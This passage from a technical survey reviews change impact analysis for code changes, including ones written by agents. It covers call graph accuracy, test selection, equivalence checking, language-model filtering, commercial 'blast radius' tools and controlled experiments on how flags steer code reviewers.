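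Shared utilities make false flags more common. Nearly every function in a large program may write to the log, so a change to the logging function can reach nearly every flow. Imports cause a similar problem in Python, where importing one file often imports many others. In the ten projects that Wang and colleagues studied, the average test file imported 83% of the source files, directly or indirectly. An analysis that only tracks which files import which would therefore connect a typical change to most tests.

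The graph can also contain edges for calls that never happen. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski gave Joern a small program with two classes that each had a `notify` function. Joern linked a call to both functions, although the program only passed in the first class.

No analysis can avoid both missed flows and false flags on every program. Suppose checkout calls `roundPrice` only after running another program *p* to completion. The change affects checkout only if *p* finishes. A perfect analysis would therefore have to determine, for every *p*, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program does.

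Designers therefore have to decide which error to accept. *Artemis* (2025), which describes a tool for finding a type of security hole in PHP websites, compares several call graph builders. Two that match functions by name had the lowest recall, as low as 5.4% in one case. Artemis adds every call that seems possible. Its recall was 98.3% to 100%, but its precision was the lowest of the group.

### Planting faults and running the tests

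Musco and colleagues measured both errors with *mutation testing*, which imitates programmers' mistakes by making small random changes to code. They planted about 17,000 faults, one at a time, in ten open-source Java projects. Each fault negated a value, shifted it by one, replaced a number with its absolute value, or swapped an arithmetic, logical or comparison operator. In the shop, a swapped comparison might turn `quantity > 10` into `quantity >= 10`, which would start a bulk discount one item early.

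For each fault, they ran the project's tests and treated those that failed as the actual impact set, leaving out faults that caused no test to fail. They then searched backwards from the faulty function through a call graph and counted every test they reached as a prediction. In one example from Apache Commons Lang, the search found 7 of the 14 tests that failed, along with 23 that passed.

Musco and colleagues repeated this with four call graphs. The first, from an existing tool called JavaPDG, often had no node for a function that replaces an inherited one, so it had no path from a fault there to other code. The second, their own basic graph, fixed that. The third added class hierarchy analysis, and the fourth added fields as well. They list results for 50 combinations of project and fault type, and the table gives the plain averages of those results.

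| Call graph | Precision | Recall | Faults with no failing test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaPDG | 44% | 47% | 41% |
| Basic | 59% | 69% | 61% |
| Basic + class hierarchy | 45% | 84% | 76% |
| Basic + class hierarchy + fields | 38% | 86% | 80% |

Musco and colleagues prefer the basic graph because it most often had the best F-score. For flagging flows, the graph with class hierarchy analysis looks like the better choice, because it misses about half as many affected tests, and that is worth some extra false flags. Adding fields barely improves recall and lowers precision again. Even the fullest graph missed at least one failing test for about a fifth of the faults.

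Accuracy also varied widely between projects, which the averages don't show. With class hierarchy analysis, recall for Google's Gson library was between 88% and 100%, but precision was never above 24%. For Apache Commons Collections, recall stayed below 60%. Accuracy depended much more on the project than on the type of fault, so a team can't assume that another project's results will carry over to its own. Some of the apparent misses were caused by the tests rather than the search. The tests of Apache Commons IO ran in parallel and sometimes failed because they were writing to the same files.

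It is less clear how well these results apply to coding agents. A planted fault changes one expression in one function, whereas an agent's pull request may edit dozens of functions and apply a misunderstood requirement consistently to all of them. A search that starts from dozens of functions reaches more flows, so recall may rise simply because the tool flags nearly everything. Agents can also omit a necessary change, for example by updating the server but not the phone app, and none of the five fault types imitates this kind of omission.

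Tests are also an imperfect stand-in for flows. Many tests call a function directly or through one or two others, while a flow starts at a button or an address and may pass through a framework, a configuration file and a network request, where static analysis is most likely to miss a connection. Recall is therefore probably lower for flows than for tests. Precision may be higher than measured, because a test fails only if it checks the value that changed, so some predictions counted as false may have been right.

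### Learning which calls pass a fault on

The search treats all edges alike, but some calls pass on the effects of a fault far more often than others. Musco, Carette and colleagues (2016), in *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction*, gave every edge a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0. Whenever a planted fault in a function made a test fail, they updated the weight *w* of each edge on the paths between the two:

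w ← (w + p) / 2

Here *p* is the share of faults in that function that broke that test. To predict the effects of a new fault, the search skips every edge with a weight under 0.2. If *p* is 0.8, one update raises an edge's weight to 0.4, so the search follows it. If *p* is 0.1, updates raise the weight to 0.05, then 0.075, but never above 0.1, so the search skips the edge unless other failures raise its weight.

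They tried this on 6,000 faults in Apache Commons Lang and Collections, training on nine tenths and testing on the rest, ten times over. Precision rose from 52% to 74%, while recall stayed at 85%. A simpler rule, which sets an edge's weight to 1 once the edge has passed on a failure, did almost as well, with 71% precision and 86% recall. Most of the gain therefore came from dropping edges that had never passed on a failure.

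The training and test faults came from the same two programs and the same five fault types, and the researchers picked the 0.2 threshold because it gave the best results, so the gain on real changes would probably be smaller. A team would also need to plant its own faults for training, because developers rarely commit a change that breaks a test. Weights can only remove flags, so they don't help with the invoice e-mail, because the graph has no path from it to checkout or any other entry point.

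### Comparing call graphs with running programs

Another way to check a call graph is to run the program, record which functions call which, and look for recorded calls that the graph lacks. This measures recall for the calls that happened. It is a weaker test of precision, since a call in the graph that didn't occur during the recording may still be possible.

Java has the best results. *Tai-e* (2022) reports that its analysis framework, also called Tai-e, found 91% of recorded calls on average, compared with 68% to 84% for three other tools. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) reports a median recall of 88%, which rose to 94% with the best support for dynamic features, but that support made the analysis much slower. Surprisingly, objects created by non-Java code and calls made by the Java virtual machine itself caused more of the gaps than reflective calls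 did.

In the newest Java comparison, Rafieian and colleagues counted missed calls and looked for their causes. On the same 28 real programs, the framework WALA missed 241 calls, OPAL missed 507 and Soot missed 606. The researchers kept only programs in which all three had missed something, so the counts don't show how common such gaps are. An AI agent then traced missed calls to the responsible lines in each framework's code and added warnings there. In cross-validation, the warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missed calls in programs that the agent had not used to create them. A flagging tool could use such warnings to show reviewers where its list of flows may be incomplete. Soot's maintainers fixed three of the reported gaps.

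Results for Android, the platform CAT was built for, are much worse. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) checked 13 static tools against running apps and found that the tools missed an average of 61% of the functions that ran.

For JavaScript, Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a recall of 62% for WALA. In their own experiments with 50 popular libraries, the analysis tool CodeQL couldn't determine the target of 60% of calls. They trained a neural network to suggest targets, and the right function was among its top five suggestions in 72% of cases. That would help a person checking a single call, but a search for affected flows would have to follow all five suggestions, which would produce false flags. *Context-Sensitive Pointer Analysis for ArkTS* reports the best recent result for a related language, one based on TypeScript. On 12 small apps whose calls experts had labelled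 by hand, its tool had a precision near 100% and a recall more than ten points above older methods.

Python tools miss even more. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which PyCG, a leading call graph builder for Python, found 49% of the recorded calls in 39 projects. It crashed or ran out of time or memory on another 11 projects.

Recall for single calls can also be misleading, because a search must follow a whole chain of calls to reach a flow. If a graph contains each call with a probability of 91%, independently of the others, a chain of five calls is complete only 62% of the time. The search may still reach the flow through another chain, but one missing call can also cut off a large part of the program.

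Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran asciinema in many different ways and saw 124 of its 134 functions run. Starting from the program's entry points, Joern's call graph reached only 11 of those 124 functions, or 9%. Adding just four missing calls would have connected another 50. In a second program, Sublist3r, the graph reached 51 of the 70 functions that ran. These are unusually hard cases, because the researchers chose programs on which Joern's graph disagreed with one built by hand. Still, they used the graph much as a flagging tool would. A security scanner had reported six possible problems in the two programs, and the analysis placed five of them in unreachable code, where a team would normally stop looking, even though all five were in functions that ran.

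The handmade graph was also unreliable as a reference. PyCG's developers had spent about ten hours per project making such graphs, yet 57 of the 66 asciinema functions that neither graph showed as reachable did run. This is a reason to be cautious about trials such as CAT's, in which researchers checked the affected elements by reading the code.

### Choosing which tests to run

*Regression test selection* means choosing which tests to run again after a change. It is similar to flagging flows, and skipping a test that should have run corresponds to missing a flow. Researchers call a selection *safe* if it includes every affected test. Safety alone is easy to achieve by running every test, and Jones warns that a cautious static analysis can end up selecting them all.

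Wang and colleagues evaluated test selection on 500 real commits from ten Python projects with up to 426,000 lines of code. To find the affected tests, they modified every changed function to record when it ran, then ran all the tests. On average, a commit affected 19% of the test files. They compared three tools, two of which they wrote themselves.

| Tool | What it tracks | Test files skipped | Precision | Safe commits |
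|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelRTS | imports written in the files | 28% | 24% | 76.6% |
| EkstaP | all imports, including hidden ones | 7% | 21% | 100% |
| NameRTS | names of functions, classes and variables, plus records of earlier runs | 70% | 67% | 99.6% |

BabelRTS, the purely static tool, skipped at least one test it should have run on 23.4% of commits. Much of that came from two projects. In Matplotlib, it skipped a needed test on 86% of commits because it looked for source code in the project's top folder, while Matplotlib keeps it in `lib/matplotlib`. In Pylint, it did so on 52%, because of the plugins. A team that tried the tool on its own code might well notice and fix such a failure, but the tool also skipped a needed test on 12% of commits in the other eight projects.

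EkstaP closes those gaps while still tracking whole files. It never skipped an affected test, but the tradeoff was that it couldn't skip any tests in three projects.

NameRTS matches functions by name and doesn't build a call graph. If a test uses the name `get_value`, the tool treats every function with that name as one the test may need, as long as the test can reach the function's class. This creates many false connections, some of which NameRTS removes using simple rules about what a name can refer to and records of which functions each test ran before. Without these two steps, it still skipped 44% of test files, more than either of the other tools. Wang and colleagues count a test as affected if it runs a changed function, even if the result is the same. The tool's precision of 67% would be lower if they counted only tests whose results changed, which is the standard that matters to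 a reviewer.

NameRTS was unsafe on two commits. One was the Sphinx change, where the call came from an external library. The other was in Pylint, where an earlier test had left data in a shared cache. The next test used the cached data, so it never called the function that led to the changed code. NameRTS had no record of that call, so it dropped the connection to the changed code and skipped two affected test files.

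## Narrowing the list of flags with behaviour checks, run-time records and language models

When a change touches shared code, the search can flag too many flows to help a reviewer decide where to look. If an agent edits the online shop's logging function, for example, the search might flag 38 of the shop's 40 flows. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* cites an evaluation of Chianti, an older Java tool that lists the tests a change may affect. For a program called Daikon, the list contained 52% of the unit tests on average.

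Many dependencies make no practical difference. *DepRadar* (2026) cites a study in which 73.3% of the Java projects that depended on libraries with known vulnerabilities were practically unaffected by them. A tool that could recognise such cases would save reviewers a lot of time, but any method that shortens the list can also drop a flow that changed.

### Discarding changes that keep behaviour the same

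The filter that needs the least computation parses the old and new versions of a file and compares their syntax trees instead of their text, so it ignores changes to line breaks and spacing. Grübel (2025), in *Where AI succeeds and fails in predicting breaking changes in code review*, describes how Baz, a company that sells an automated reviewer, uses this filter to remove reformatting before passing the rest to a language model. The filter rarely discards anything important, but it leaves most harmless edits in place, because even swapping the two sides of an addition changes the tree.

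*Refactoring* means restructuring code without changing what it does, and a refactoring detector recognises common patterns such as renaming a variable. Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran RefactoringMiner, a leading detector, on 100 pairs of Java methods that return the same outputs for the same inputs (*How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*). They applied the refactorings it found to one method of each pair and measured how much of the difference between the two methods disappeared.

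On average, 20.0% of the difference went away. Matching the names by hand and running the detector repeatedly raised this to 33.9%. The researchers then catalogued 67 further operations, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `foreach` loop, and applied them by hand, raising the figure to 77.5%. A partial explanation is of little use for filtering flags, because the unexplained part might change behaviour. RefactoringMiner accounted for the whole difference in only two of the 100 pairs, and the larger catalogue did so in 53. The pairs came from a collection of equivalent methods, not successive versions of one method, so the detector would probably do better on ordinary refactorings.

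Recognising a refactoring also doesn't prove that it was done correctly. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the programming tool Eclipse, whose "Push Down Method" command moves a method from a class to a subclass. In the example, the method calls `super.k()`, which runs the parent class's version of `k`. After the move, the parent is a different class, so the program prints 20 instead of 10.

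Agents make this filter harder to apply. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found signs that agents often refactor nearby code in the same commit as a feature or bug fix, so a tool has to judge each function separately. Their refactorings can also introduce errors. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), 106 of 1,455 refactorings written by language models (7%) broke at least one caller in a way the researchers' checks could detect.

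An *equivalence checker* tries to prove that two versions of a function always return the same result. It turns each version into a logical formula relating inputs to outputs, and a solver then looks for a member of the set

D = { x : f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x) }

If the solver proves that D is empty, the tool can remove the function from the list of changed functions before searching for flows. For the shop's new rounding rule, the solver would find an amount such as $2.375, which the two versions round differently. If the agent had only renamed a variable in `roundPrice`, D would be empty and all four flags would disappear.

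*Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (Gyori, Lahiri and Partush, 2016) describes an impact analysis that uses this idea. Its example, based on real commits to the Coreutils command-line programs, has three edits, two of which preserve behaviour. An ordinary analysis traces the effects of all three through the program and marks nearly every statement in the printing functions as affected. The paper's analysis also checks which variables keep the same values at each call, and it finds the one unchanged line that the edits affect. On 322 real changes, it reduced the number of statements marked as affected by 35% on average. The number of flagged flows might fall by less, since a flow stays flagged if even one path to it remains.

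In the same example, one of the printing functions is identical in both versions but prints something different because its caller now passes it another character. A tool can therefore stop treating an equivalent function as a source of change, but it must keep the function in the map because the effects of changes elsewhere may still pass through it.

Solvers often fail to finish. *PASDA* (2023) describes a checker with eight possible verdicts, including "maybe equivalent", "unknown" and "timeout". *Boost the Impact of Continuous Formal Verification in Industry* (2019) describes a system that compares syntax trees first, runs the equivalence check only if they differ, and assumes that the behaviour changed if the check times out. This rule is sensible because a slow solver then causes some false flags but doesn't hide an affected flow.

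Language models can also judge whether two pieces of code behave the same, and they have improved quickly. *EquiBench* (2025) reported best accuracies of 62.3% and 68.8% on its two hardest categories, where guessing would give 50%. A year later, Gheyi and colleagues tested newer models on 226 refactoring bugs from three Java programming tools. In 185 of them the new code didn't compile, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 225 of the 226 right. GPT-5.4 got 38 of the 41 behaviour changes right, and in a separate test it recognised 48 of 50 correct refactorings.

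However, the bug examples were only 3 to 28 lines long and came from public reports, so the models may have seen them in training. Results also depended on the settings. With randomness turned off, GPT-5.4 caught only 24 of the 41 behaviour changes and labelled 15 of the 41 behaviour-preserving. A filter that relied on these verdicts would have removed the flags for those 15. A verdict that behaviour changed is easier to trust than a verdict that it didn't, because only the first comes with a test that a reviewer can run to confirm that it passes on the old code and fails on the new code.

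### Adding records of past runs

Run-time records show which code a flow has used. A coverage tool records which functions run during each test. In production, a tracing system gives each request an identifier. Services pass the identifier along and write it to their logs, so that engineers can reconstruct the request's path.

Run-time records can add connections that static analysis missed. A trace of one paid order would show `sendInvoice` calling `cartTotal` and then `roundPrice`, and the tool could flag the invoice e-mail whenever either changes. Records can also confirm an existing flag by showing that a flow has run the changed function, but they can't show that its result will differ.

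Using run-time records to remove flags is riskier. Suppose the tracing system keeps 1% of requests, and customers close their accounts 50 times a week. The chance that a week's records contain no account closure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so a tool that dropped every flag the records didn't confirm would often drop the flag for account closure. The records also describe the old version of the program, so they can't show a path that the pull request creates.

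The test selection tool NameRTS made this kind of mistake in Wang and colleagues' trial when it dropped a connection missing from its records. Few impact tools for pull requests seem to use production records. The *Impact Analysis* guide for ckb, a command-line tool, describes an option to include telemetry when listing what depends on a function.

### Running the flow before and after the change

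A tool can check more directly by running each flagged flow on both versions of the code and comparing the results. For the shop, it could put a notebook in the cart, apply the discount and pay, first with the old code and then with the new. If the total on the checkout page drops by a cent, the flag was right, and the reviewer can look at the two screens side by side.

The comparison has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as the time on a receipt. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that compares test results from the two versions of a pull request. The paper notes that identical errors often produce different output because the error report includes line numbers.

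Whether a behaviour check reveals a change depends on the inputs. A $2.50 notebook at 5% off comes to $2.375, which reveals the new rounding rule, but a $10 notebook at the same discount costs $9.50 under both rules. According to *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a discrepancy shows that two versions are not equivalent, while finding none in a limited number of runs is weaker evidence that they are. A tool could therefore move a flow down the list after ten matching runs, but it shouldn't treat the flow as checked.

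After a tool finds a difference, someone has to decide whether the author intended it. Testora gives a language model the code change and both outputs and asks it several questions. If any of five answers suggests that the difference is expected or irrelevant, Testora treats it as intended. This reduces false alarms but probably misses more faults.

*DiffTestGen* (2026) presents a tool that writes tests aimed at the changed code. In 70 pull requests, it found differences in behaviour that all the tools it was compared with missed. The researchers passed up to five tests from each of these pull requests to Testora's classifier, which flagged seven of the 70 as containing an unintended change. They inspected these seven and found a real bug in five. They didn't inspect the other 63, so the number of bugs the classifier missed is unknown.

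The 63 are also relevant to review. A reviewer may want to see that a flow now behaves differently even if the author meant it to, since the author may have misunderstood what users need. An agent that misreads a request will usually describe the wrong behaviour as intended in its pull request, and a classifier that relies on that description will then accept it.

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) offers a partial answer with ORION, a tool that first lists what should change and what should stay the same, based on the purpose of the pull request and on what existing callers assume. It then generates tests around the boundaries between the two and runs them on the code before and after the change. For the gift-card form, a test checking that "1,250" still means 1,250 dollars would have exposed the fault in the new comma rule.

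### Ranking the flags

Ranking leaves every flag on the list but puts the most important ones first. The simplest way to rank them is by distance in the graph, on the assumption that an effect is more likely to fade over a long chain of calls. This doesn't help in the shop, where the cart page, checkout, order history and admin report are each two calls from `roundPrice`, so the false flag ranks the same as the true ones.

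Ranking flows by usage would put the checkout above the admin report, because customers open the checkout far more often than staff open the report, but it would rank refunds too low. A team can correct for this by weighting each flow by the harm a fault could cause, although someone has to choose the weights and keep them up to date. Meta's system instead learns a risk score from past changes.

Another signal is the share of inputs for which the old and new code behave differently. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, calculate it by repeatedly halving the range of possible inputs until a solver can show that the versions always agree or always differ within a piece, or the search reaches a set depth. One security patch for the Linux kernel changed the behaviour for 87.5% of the possible values of a variable. Another affected only 56 values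 out of about 4.3 billion. Sarker and colleagues suggest testing the first patch more thoroughly.

The share of possible inputs that a change affects is a poor guide to the share of real ones, however. The shop's two rounding rules give different results for half of all amounts in tenths of a cent. But if the shop priced everything in whole dollars, a 5% discount would always give whole cents, and no customer would notice the change. Conversely, the 56 values could be the ones everybody uses.

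Some rankings use the code itself. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (2026) presents ATHENA, which combines a dependence graph with a neural network trained to recognise related code. On bug fixes from 25 Java projects, ATHENA listed at least one affected method in its first ten suggestions in 81% of cases. Its mean average precision, which also depends on how high it ranks the other affected methods, was only 35%. Someone who read only the top ten would usually find an affected method but could easily miss others.

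artk0de's *Impact Analysis & Blast Radius*, the guide to a code search tool, shows a ranking that adds up how many files import a piece of code, how often it changes and how often it needed bug fixes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that measures how central a component is in the network of services, so that a one-line change to a default timeout can rank above a much longer edit. Both methods rank the changed code, which helps in choosing between pull requests. They don't help a reviewer choose between the 38 flows that depend on the same logging function.

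### Giving a language model the graph

A language model can read the code along each path and assess whether the change would affect the user-facing flow. Given the new `roundPrice` and the path to the admin report, it might mark the flag as unlikely because courier fees are already in whole cents. If it is also given the scheduler's configuration file, it might suggest the missing link to the invoice e-mail.

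Stengg, Macho and Pinzger have tested a model on its own and, with katIA, a model combined with static analysis. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) reports the test of the model on its own. GPT-5 received a link to a Java project on GitHub and the names of the entities (classes, methods and fields) where a change began, and had to name every other entity that would need changing as a result. The median F-score over 40 commits was zero, so on at least half of them it named no entity correctly. The best quarter of commits scored at least 0.22, or at least 0.40 when GPT-5 was also given the changed lines.

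GPT-5 had to read the code through web searches, a serious handicap compared with a coding agent that can search a local copy. An answer also counted only if it gave the exact full name. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a current agent could do without a call graph.

For katIA, the researchers labelled 263 bug-fixing commits from 22 Java projects. Static analysis first lists everything directly connected to the starting change, such as a method's callers and the methods it calls. In the simpler version of katIA, a model receives this list, the starting change and the bug report in a single prompt, then removes or adds entries. In the other version, one agent collects evidence for each entry, a second revises the list and a third formats it.

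| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| With GPT-5.4 Mini, one prompt | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| With Qwen3 Coder Plus, one prompt | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash, three agents | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

With Gemini, a single prompt doubled precision and left recall almost unchanged, so the model mainly worked as a filter. The three agents also raised recall by ten percentage points, which filtering alone can't do. They took a median of 11 seconds per commit, compared with 0.6 seconds for the single prompt, but the extra time hardly matters when a pull request waits hours for a reviewer. GPT-5.4 Mini, however, removed enough correct entries to reduce recall.

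These scores are low partly because the correct answers include only the entities that developers also edited, not everything that behaves differently. The three people who labelled the commits also found the task difficult. When they separately labelled the same 100 commits, the entities that any two of them considered affected overlapped by only 51% on average. The static analysis looks only one step away from the change, and the models are small or fairly old and couldn't open the repository. A stronger model with the full call graph and the code would probably score higher, but it is unclear how much of that improvement would come from the graph.

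Some evidence on that question comes from outside program code. *DRILS* (2026) describes a system that predicts which written requirements a change to another requirement will affect, using two agents to propose answers and a third to reject false ones. Its average F-score on three sets of car-industry requirements was 81%. Both recall and F-score fell when the researchers removed the dependency graph.

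Language models can also build the call graph. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports that a model found every function called by a given function in 93.22% of the cases checked by hand. Finding callers is harder because they can be anywhere in the program. A flagging tool could avoid searching for them by having the model list the calls made by every function and then reversing the edges, but the model would have to process the whole program. Errors would also add up along a chain of calls, as they do in a static call graph.

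Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Across three runs of katIA's single prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini returned the same list for only 57 of the 263 commits, Qwen for 110 and Gemini for 262. With an inconsistent model, a flag could disappear just because someone reran the prompt.

Designers disagree about how much freedom to give the model. *From Ripple to Boundary* (2026) computes the set of affected flows from a graph of design documents and code, so the agent doesn't have to guess where the effects of its change end. This gives repeatable results but can't recover a link missing from the graph. KatIA lets the model add entries, and a team that does the same could require a file and line number for each one. The link to the invoice e-mail would pass that check, because the configuration file names `sendInvoice`.

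### How current tools show impact on a pull request

Several companies and open-source projects now offer impact displays, usually called "blast radius". Their documentation shows what designers have chosen to present to reviewers, but not whether it helps them.

Supermodel's *blast radius* command comes closest to flagging flows. It takes a set of code changes, follows the call and dependency graphs, and lists the affected entry points with a risk score. impactgraph traces changes beyond the program into its data, from functions through services and database tables to the dashboards that staff use. It can post its report as a comment on the pull request, with a test plan and the names of people to notify.

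CodeRabbit's *Security Blast Radius* draws a graph with the changed components in the middle. Selecting a connection shows its type, a confidence level and the lines of code that support it. The graph may label code outside the pull request "potentially impacted", which the guide says doesn't confirm a defect. A language model writes the names and summaries but can't add components or connections. CodeRabbit hides lower-ranked candidates to keep the graph readable and states how many of the total it is showing.

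Other tools reduce the result to a single verdict. Qodo's *Assess risk with blast radius* describes a risk label shown beside each pull request's title. A one-line edit to a production database's settings can get a higher rating than a long documentation update. blast-radius, a command-line tool, can block a change that affects more than a chosen number of files, such as 50. That limit would block every edit to the shop's logging function but would probably allow the comma rule that broke the gift-card form.

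ZeroPath is unusually open about the gaps in *blast radius*, its tool for checking upgrades of external libraries. According to its documentation, the tool can't detect calls made through reflection. It also won't flag a function as breaking if the name and parameters stay the same but the behaviour changes, for example because the new version checks its input more strictly. `roundPrice` also kept its name and parameters when its behaviour changed.

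## Experiments with reviewers who are shown where to look

An accurate flag helps little if reviewers ignore it, and it can do harm if it distracts them from faults elsewhere. No published experiment seems to have tested flags for user-facing flows on agent-written code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier controlled experiments on code review, only one of which gave reviewers an impact analysis. The evidence therefore comes from tools that list affected products or code, and from experiments that steered reviewers in other ways, such as reordering files or showing them someone else's comments.

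### BLIMP Tracer at Dell EMC

BLIMP Tracer (Wen, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), a tool built for a product team at Dell EMC, is probably the closest thing to flow flags that a company has tried on its own reviewers. The team's software backs up and recovers company data and has over ten million lines of code. The tool was meant to show reviewers which customer-facing products a change could affect, so that they could spend more time on the changes with the widest reach.

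The tool uses the *build dependency graph*, which records the files that go into each deliverable (a finished program or library). Every 30 minutes it checks the team's review tool for new changes. It follows the graph from each changed file to the deliverables, finds their names in an internal document, and posts the list as a comment on the change, with a link to a full report. Extracting the graph requires building the whole product, so the tool does this only twice a day. If a change adds files or edits the build instructions, the report includes a warning that the list may be incomplete. The graph connects whole files, so the list can include deliverables that the edit doesn't affect.

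The researchers first surveyed developers about how they judged the impact of a change. Of the 45 on-site developers invited, 12 answered, and four off-site developers also took part. The paper's abstract describes a study with 45 developers, but that is the number invited on site. Nine of the 16 respondents said they start a review by applying the change and building the product, and six start by checking what the change affects. Only two had ever used an impact analysis tool. Twelve relied on their own knowledge of the software, eleven asked colleagues and ten searched the code with general tools such as `grep`. One developer spent 70 to 80% of his reviewing time assessing impact because, he said, "the real problems come with the files that depend on the change".

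Five developers then each estimated how many components and deliverables a change would affect and named some of them. They used whatever method they liked, and the researchers timed them. Afterwards, the developers used BLIMP Tracer on the same change. Wen and colleagues report that the tool made all five faster and more accurate.

Five participants are too few to establish much about developers in general. Even if the tool helped only 55% of developers, about one such study in twenty would find that it helped all five participants. The design is a bigger problem, because the task was to name affected deliverables and the tool prints their names. Participants had also already studied the change by hand before they used the tool. The paper gives no times or accuracy scores, and it mentions no independent list of correct answers. Participants had volunteered for the interviews and, as the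 researchers acknowledge, may have wanted to be positive. Nobody had to find a bug, so the study can't show that listing the affected deliverables improves reviews.

It does suggest that experienced developers underestimate impact. Three of the five said that without a dedicated tool they would check only the components directly affected by the changed file. Two developers, each with eleven years on the product, found deliverables in the report that they hadn't expected. One of them called a dependency "odd" and needed time to work out the reason for it.

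### Impact analysis and the bugs reviewers find

*Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis*, by Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes, describes a 2019 experiment that tested whether impact analysis helps people find bugs. The 11 participants, eight graduate students and three professional developers, reviewed changes to three JavaScript projects they didn't know. Each change edited one file and added 10 to 30 lines. In three of the tasks, participants had seven minutes to find a planted bug. In the fourth, they had to find every call to a function whose behaviour had changed.

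Participants worked with three displays. The first showed only the changed lines, as GitHub does. The second also highlighted the results of an ordinary impact analysis, which finds code that uses a changed value or runs only under a changed condition. This addition gave no statistically significant benefit. The researchers attribute this to noise, because the analysis treated even a moved bracket as a change and did not separate harmless renaming from new behaviour.

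The third display used SemCIA, their own tool, which compares syntax trees and shows different kinds of effect separately. The table compares SemCIA with the plain display. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Task | Time saved with SemCIA | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Find a variable that hides another of the same name | 46–75% | 0.013 |
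| Find a wrong condition | no clear difference | 0.378 |
| Find wrong arguments in a function call | 76–84% | 0.01 |
| Find calls to changed functions | 29–59% | 0.015 |

SemCIA helped most where reviewers would otherwise have had to search unchanged code. In the longest file, which had six calls to find, participants found 29% of them with the plain display, 42% with ordinary impact analysis and all of them with SemCIA. The wrong conditions were already visible in the changed lines, and some participants said the tool made them harder to find because it hid the surrounding code.

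These gains are probably larger than a team would see in practice. Participants knew which kind of bug to look for and had just practised finding one. Each combination of change and display had only two to five reviews per task, so one person could change a success rate by 20 percentage points or more. SemCIA also analyzes only one file at a time, so the experiment didn't test long paths from a changed function to a button. Still, the poor result for ordinary impact analysis suggests that reviewers may not benefit from a list of flagged flows if many of the flags are false.

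### What reviewers miss when something guides them

The order of files affects what reviewers notice, even though it usually has nothing to do with risk. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a Java change with five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped those files for about half the participants. One bug was a *corner case*, an unusual input that the code handles wrongly, and it denied customers at membership level 2 their discount. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. Putting the file last reduced the odds of finding the bug by 64% (p = 0.011).

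The other bug was a missing `break` statement that made shipping to the UK too expensive. Participants found it 52% of the time when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.346). On average, they had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Over 70% of participants thought the position of the bugs had not affected them, so reviewers may not notice when a tool steers their attention.

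Comments from an earlier reviewer are more like a static-analysis flag. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) gave 85 developers one of two Java changes to review, each with three bugs. Some participants saw a comment pointing out one of the bugs. The researchers counted how many participants found a second bug of the same type and how many found a bug of a different type.

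| Bug to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1: same type (missing check for an empty value) | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Change 1: different type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Change 2: same type (corner case) | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Change 2: different type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Reviewers rarely check whether a function's inputs are empty, and the comment on the first change, which pointed out one such bug, reminded them to look for others. Seeing that comment multiplied their odds of finding the second bug by 12 (p < 0.001), although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 68. The comment about a corner case had no clear effect, probably because reviewers look for corner cases anyway.

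Spadini and colleagues expected the comments to distract reviewers from the other type of bug, but found no significant evidence of this. Their data don't rule it out, however. Across both changes, 63% of reviewers who saw a comment found the other bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. For the first change, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.09 to 2.00, so the comment could have cut the odds of finding the other bug by about 90% or doubled them.

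An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did find a shift in attention. Spadini and colleagues write that reviewers who read the tests before the rest of the code found more defects in the tests and just as many in the rest, but reported fewer maintainability problems there. Splitting a large change into smaller ones is another way to guide reviewers. According to *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), it reduced the number of wrongly reported issues but not the number of defects missed.

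Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest sign of narrowed attention. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, including wrong logic, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Twenty-nine developers then completed 72 reviews. A third of these started without an earlier review, and a third started from a review written by GPT-4. The rest started from a review that listed every planted issue, which participants believed a tool had written.

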